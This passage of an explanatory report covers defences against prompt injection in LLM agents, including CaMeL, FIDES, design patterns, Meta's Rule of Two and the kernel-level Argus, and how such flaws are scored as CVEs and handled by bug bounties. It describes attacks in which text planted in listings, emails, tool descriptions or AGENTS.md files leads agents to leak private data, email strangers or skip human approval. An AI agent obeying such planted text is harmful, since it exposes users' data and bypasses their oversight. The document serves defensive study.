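On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policies, and never against FIDES with them. The last result needs some caution because AgentDojo's automatic checker counted three successes, which the researchers rejected after reading the three cases. They had also labelled a field untrusted only if the benchmark contained an attack on it, and a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

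The policies reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed:

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. FIDES did worst in travel, where the policies allowed many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

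### Six design patterns

CaMeL and FIDES are fairly general systems, and a developer with one narrow product can often use something simpler. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

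| Pattern | How it works | What a planted listing could still do to the flight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead the traveller, if she reads it herself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | Change what the email to the sister contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each listing and returns a restricted answer, such as a price | Misstate the price in that one listing |
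| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the listings | Change the values that this model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Much the same as before, because this pattern mainly stops direct injection |

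One of the paper's ten case studies is a booking assistant. An instruction in a hotel's description could make an unrestricted assistant book an expensive suite or put the guest's personal data in a comments field. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that the assistant plan its steps from the user's request alone and use an isolated model to rate each hotel. They also suggest a calendar tool that returns free times but not event descriptions, which a stranger may have written in an invitation.

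"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model. It recommends that developers build agents for specific applications and combine design patterns, because no single pattern is likely to cover every threat.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) without redesigning the agent's planning. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

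- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes, such as deleting a file, that do damage without sending data out.

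One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information. It has the first two properties, so Meta restricts the third. The user must confirm every reservation or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources. It may not open addresses it has written itself, because it could put private data into them.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse. Unlike CaMeL's policies, it can't distinguish an email to the traveller's sister from one to a stranger. Meta cautions that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answers, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if the user confirms a warning without thinking.

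### Ordinary controls

Least privilege limits the damage from an attack, however it begins. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less where possible. Granting access to each project separately would have contained the GitHub attack described earlier.

Narrowing a single tool's parameters limits it in the same way. A flight search that accepts two airports, dates and a number of bags has no field for a medical appointment. An email tool that sends only to saved contacts can't write to a stranger. Tools can also do more than their names suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a standard command for finding files can also run code on them, and recommend a replacement that only searches.

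LangChain's maths tool showed why an application shouldn't pass a model's output to exec(). Any code an agent has to run belongs in a sandbox, but the sandbox has to contain the data the code needs. In the design-patterns paper's example of an agent that analyses a database, a sandbox protects the production system, but private records can still leak through the agent's charts and answers.

Limits on outbound traffic address this kind of leak. In 2023, Willison recommended that assistants show links and images only from approved sites. EchoLeak showed that one unsafe site on the list can defeat this protection, so the list should be short.

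### Human approval and fatigue

Willison expected people who face many approval requests to start clicking "OK" as fast as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a long email is much harder to review with a voice assistant than on a screen, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in a message.

CaMeL can reduce the number of approval requests by asking the user only when a tool call fails a policy check. If an assistant makes 40 tool calls in a day and only two fail because they send data to a new recipient, the user makes two decisions instead of 40. She also has a specific reason to look closely at both calls.

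### Enforcement in the operating system

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that no developer could list in advance. In 2026, Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a defence that works in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or connect to a network, whatever text prompted the action. Argus can therefore protect an existing agent without changes to its code, whereas CaMeL requires developers to replace the software that handles tool calls.

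Argus records the user's typed request and uses it to work out which files and addresses the task needs. It also tracks programs that have read sensitive files, such as those storing passwords. If one of these programs, or a program it has passed data to, tries to connect to an address the task doesn't call for, Argus holds the connection while it checks. If the connection fails the check, Argus ends only that program, and the agent can try another way to finish the task. By default, Argus ends the session after ten such interventions.

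The researchers tested Argus with real commands in 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones. It stopped 61.1% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, with a mean of 74.1% across four models. Agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness, and Argus interfered with legitimate work much less than CaMeL or FIDES did in their tests.

Argus uses a language model to judge unclear cases, so it isn't fully rule-based. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only permitted operations, such as writing false content to a file the user asked the agent to edit. For the flight assistant, emails to the sister and to a stranger would both appear at the kernel level as a connection to the mail service, so Argus probably wouldn't distinguish them.

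### What products have adopted

The product changes described in earlier sections, such as Visual Studio Code's approval step for sensitive settings and GitHub's scan for secrets, are mostly ordinary controls. They are easier to add to an existing product than a new planner, but each covers only certain files, channels or kinds of data.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August for companies, also focuses on limiting actions. It says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there, so security teams need to verify whom it is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The guide is advice to customers and doesn't show how many follow it.

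### The flight assistant with these controls

The traveller wants the cheapest return flight from Lisbon to Oslo, and wants the answer sent to her sister. The travel company could apply most of these controls without making that task harder:

| Control | Outcome it blocks | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fixes its tool calls before it reads any listings | A listing triggers an extra email or search | A listing affects which flight the assistant picks |
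| The sister's address comes only from the traveller's contacts | The email goes to a stranger | The email contains a false fare |
| The search tool accepts only route, dates, passengers and bags | The search firm learns about her medical appointment | The firm still learns where she is going |
| The assistant can't open her old bookings for this task | An attacker steals them through the assistant | An attacker could still target data the task does need |
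| The calculator accepts only arithmetic | An attacker runs code on the company's server | The total is wrong because the fare was |
| The answer can't load outside images or links | Private data leaks through a web address | Data leaks through an approved service |
| The traveller approves the finished email | An obviously wrong message goes out | She approves it without reading, or the mail service secretly copies it |

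None of these controls can detect a false fare. The company could have a separate model extract the price from each listing and let ordinary code pick the lowest. A hostile review then couldn't affect the choice, but an airline could still advertise a price it won't honour. Checking the fare with a second source before sending the email would help.

### When the lost usefulness is worth it

These designs suit tasks whose steps the assistant can work out from the request. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to read a result before it could choose its next action. It had to in 10% of the travel tasks, 5% of the office tasks, about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Some of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked many of those by design.

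A flight assistant should therefore lose little usefulness in principle, although FIDES's travel results show that a model can handle the restrictions badly. A coding agent would lose more, because it often has to read an error message or someone else's documentation before it can choose its next step. Least privilege, a sandbox and kernel-level checks are more practical for coding agents, but they don't stop the agent from writing bad code inside the project.

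The benefit is also harder to see with newer models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a company relying on that benchmark would see only CaMeL's drawbacks. But the attacks were fixed, and the researchers warn that adaptive ones might succeed. A well-trained model and a narrow email tool may be enough for an assistant that only reports fares. If the assistant can also pay for tickets, one successful attack could do far more harm than many unfinished tasks, so a fixed plan with strict payment rules is probably worth the lost flexibility.

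## How these flaws are scored, reported and fixed

When someone finds a way to make an assistant leak data or run an attacker's code, users need to know whether their version is affected. Most companies look this up in the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. The catalogue predates language models, and prompt injection only partly fits it.

### What a CVE covers

Organisations called numbering authorities, many of them software makers, assign CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The flaw in LangChain's maths tool easily fits this definition. It was in one product and let an attacker take over a server, and the developers could remove the call to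 exec().

A model's tendency to obey planted text is harder to record as a CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE entry would help people fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It compares the model to a database that works as designed but that an attacker can read because of a flaw in a website. Its one exception is a model that somebody deliberately poisoned during training.

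The second "no" is less convincing for prompt injection, because some models resist it much better than others and a customer could lower the risk by switching. But no version eliminates the problem, and a company scanning its software wants to know whether one does.

The CVE rules forbid authorities from basing a decision solely on a product's use of AI. They also advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. An email that only gets past an injection filter therefore wouldn't normally get a CVE number, but EchoLeak did because the email also made Copilot leak data. According to Zafran's *No CVE, no problem*, the CVE Program's working group on AI made a similar distinction early on. In October 2025, the group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025) and emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the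 models themselves.

Ma and colleagues examined the official patches for the 41 flaws in their dataset that need a model to be exploited. Every change was in code that handles the model's part in the attack. The median patch changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for ordinary flaws in LLM software. The finding that every fix was in code is partly circular, because a flaw that nobody could repair in code would be unlikely to enter the dataset.

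Each entry can also name a type of weakness. MITRE's record puts CVE-2023-29374 in a general injection class, and newer entries can use a class specific to LLM prompts. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 19 entries in that class. One, from August 2026, is for an Amazon tool that runs Python code for agents (CVE-2026-78379). The tool was supposed to ask a person before running code, but it accepted a setting in the incoming call that turned this step off. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. Counting prompt injection flaws by the LLM-specific class alone would miss most of them, since 65.9% of the 41 flaws Ma and colleagues examined are filed under older classes for injection and code execution.

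### Calculating the maths tool's score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. For CVE-2023-29374, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added these ratings to the record under version 3.1 of the system:

| Question | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
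| Does another user have to take part? | No | 0.85 |
| How much harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High for all three | 0.56 each |

The record also rates the "scope" as unchanged, meaning that the harm stays within the vulnerable component's own security boundary. The formulas, as given in Inventive HQ's *CVSS v3.1 Calculator*, then work out as follows:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

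exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to code injection* (2023) lists the same flaw at 9.3 under the newer CVSS 4.0.

### Does asking a question count as taking part?

If the attack needed another user to take part, the fourth weight would fall from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability would then be 2.84 and the score would be 8.8, which is rated "high" instead of "critical".

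The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a proposal from the security nonprofit OWASP, describes this rating as the need for "a user, other than the attacker" to participate. NVIDIA's testers typed the hostile text themselves, so no other user was involved and 9.8 is right for the attack they demonstrated. In an indirect attack, a stranger plants text in a flight listing, and it has no effect until a traveller asks the assistant about flights. On a literal reading, she has participated, so the score should be 8.8. If the assistant checks fares every morning without being asked, no user has to participate and the score is 9.8.

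The literal reading, though, oddly treats the traveller, who only used the product for its purpose, the same as a user who must open a suspicious attachment and has a chance to refuse. CVSS 4.0 handles this better because it divides user interaction into none, passive and active, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows. The traveller's question would count as passive interaction.

The complexity rating is also debatable. CVSS has no field for an attack's chance of success, so scorers must rate an unreliable indirect attack as either low or high complexity. If they choose high (a weight of 0.44) and the attack requires a user to take part, the score drops to 7.5. The same line of code can therefore score from 7.5 to 9.8, depending on how the attacker's text arrives and how the scorer treats the model's unreliability.

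### What the score leaves out

The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, published by FIRST, the nonprofit that manages the system, explains that the base score covers qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments. A company that ran the maths tool in an empty sandbox would face far less danger than one that ran it beside a customer database, but both would see a score of 9.8 in the catalogue. Each can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but only if it knows that its software includes the tool.

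CISA's assessment in the record adds some of the information missing from the score. It lists no known exploitation, and it rates the attack as automatable and the technical impact as total, meaning a successful attacker controls the vulnerable software completely. The "automatable" rating seems a little overstated, because the tool ran inside other companies' applications and an attacker first had to find an application that passed questions to the tool.

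CVSS also distinguishes poorly between types of attack on models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft, with CVSS and three similar systems. The scores hardly varied between types of attack, though some of this similarity may come from the raters, because the ratings combined assessments from three language models. OWASP's proposal adds measures specific to AI.

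Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the flaws that need a model were rated critical, a much larger share than among ordinary software flaws. Half of their cases involve running code that a model wrote, which almost guarantees a high impact rating.

### Who has to fix what

An indirect injection passes through several parties' work, and each can change something that the others can't.

| Party | What it can change | Example |
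|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model obeys planted text | OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against automated attacks |
| Framework | What its code does with the model's output | LangChain removed exec() from its maths tool |
| Application developer | Which tools and data the model can reach, and when a person must approve | Visual Studio Code now asks before an agent edits sensitive settings |
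| Tool provider | What its tool accepts, returns and allows | GitHub scans some tool calls for secrets |

Responsibility for a flaw is usually clear when the flaw is in one party's code. It is much less clear with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because a poisoned tool description harms the user only if the protocol delivers it, the application passes it to the model and the model follows its instructions.

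Under the CVE rules, a shared specification gets a single CVE number if nobody can use it securely. Otherwise, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own number. When the authority assigning the numbers is unsure, it should treat the applications separately.

By this test, poisoned descriptions seem to be the applications' responsibility, because an application can show users the full description, detect later changes to it and check each call before running it. The counterargument is that MCP only recommends most of these precautions, and its maintainers could require more of them. Even then, the model in an application that met every requirement could still obey a poisoned description that the user had approved without understanding it.

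Under the rules, general-purpose code written to be malicious is not a vulnerability, although a legitimate product that someone has tampered with may be. This probably explains why a public database lists the email-stealing package postmark-mcp under a malware number. A company that scans only for CVE numbers would miss it.

Many frameworks are open source, and their maintainers may be few and unpaid. Speakers at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July described maintainers struggling with large numbers of AI-written reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation argued that organisations that depend on open-source software should contribute patches and expertise as well as reports. AI can also write some of the patches. Chris Nims of Capital One said about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes.

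### "Expected behaviour"

Developers sometimes decline to treat a reported problem as a security flaw. OpenAI did so with the ChatGPT plugins in 2023, and Cursor's developer did so with tools that share a name. Even the security firm that reported the attack using a planted AGENTS.md file thought the agents were working as intended.

The CVE rules give makers a strong position in such disputes, but not the final decision. The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the maker itself, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher-level body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still secret and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher must use a dispute procedure. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a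 number anyway.

The rules also affect when a flaw can be excused as intended behaviour. Authorities should treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they cause surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but may accept defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. Coding agents' use of AGENTS.md is documented, but most users would be surprised that a website might be able to put such a file in the Downloads folder, where an agent would obey it. Assigning a number to that case seems defensible, even if the makers disagree, because it would help users discuss the problem.

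A flaw can have a number and still have an inaccurate record. Authorities are advised, but not required, to update a record when a fix appears, which may explain why the range in the maths tool's record is outdated.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws privately. Its rules show what a company is prepared to treat as its own problem.

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems on 25 March, alongside its existing one for security flaws. The new bounty accepts reports of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The problem doesn't have to qualify as a security vulnerability, which avoids much of the argument about CVEs. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 reply about plugins, the new rules cover harm to users as well as to OpenAI's platform. Jailbreaks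 are out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for some of them. Researchers who test MCP tools must follow the terms of the companies that run those tools, which may rule out testing some servers.

The attack must also work at least 50% of the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that are likely to succeed if repeated. If an emailed attack works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends seven emails has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

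Microsoft (2023) classifies AI flaws by how far the model strays from its task. Inserting a command counts as a vulnerability if it makes the model perform a completely different task, but merely inserting irrelevant information does not. An email that makes an assistant forward private files qualifies. A product listing that makes a shopping assistant praise one seller may not, because the assistant is still recommending products. OpenAI's test, which requires a harmful action or leaked data, would probably exclude many such listings too, so researchers have the least incentive to report injections that bias recommendations.

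### Official guidance

*CYBERSECEVAL 3 (2024)*, a set of security tests for language models, notes that prompt injection comes first in OWASP's 2024 list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. The list helps developers decide what to check, but nobody has to follow it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the advice from NIST's AI centre on testing agents are also voluntary. The UK's cybersecurity centre likewise advises companies to plan for attacks that succeed. The mandatory CVE rules do bind numbering authorities, which can lose their status for serious or repeated breaches. But those rules cover how authorities name and publish flaws, and don't require a maker to fix them.

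Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gives more specific advice in *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023). The April 2024 edition gives the example of a web application with the same design as LangChain's maths tool, though it doesn't name the tool. An attacker could make the model write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. The guide treats indirect injection as a separate risk from this and warns that the two often occur together.

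The BSI's guide is advice as well, but it grades its recommendations. "Should" means the office strongly advises a measure, and "can" means the measure is optional but may be useful. Under the guide, companies should apply least privilege and set clear trust boundaries between the model, outside sources and added functions. They can require the user's consent before critical actions and show her which passage prompted the action. Showing the passage would help the traveller more than an approval button alone, because she would see that the request to email her bookings came from a hotel review.
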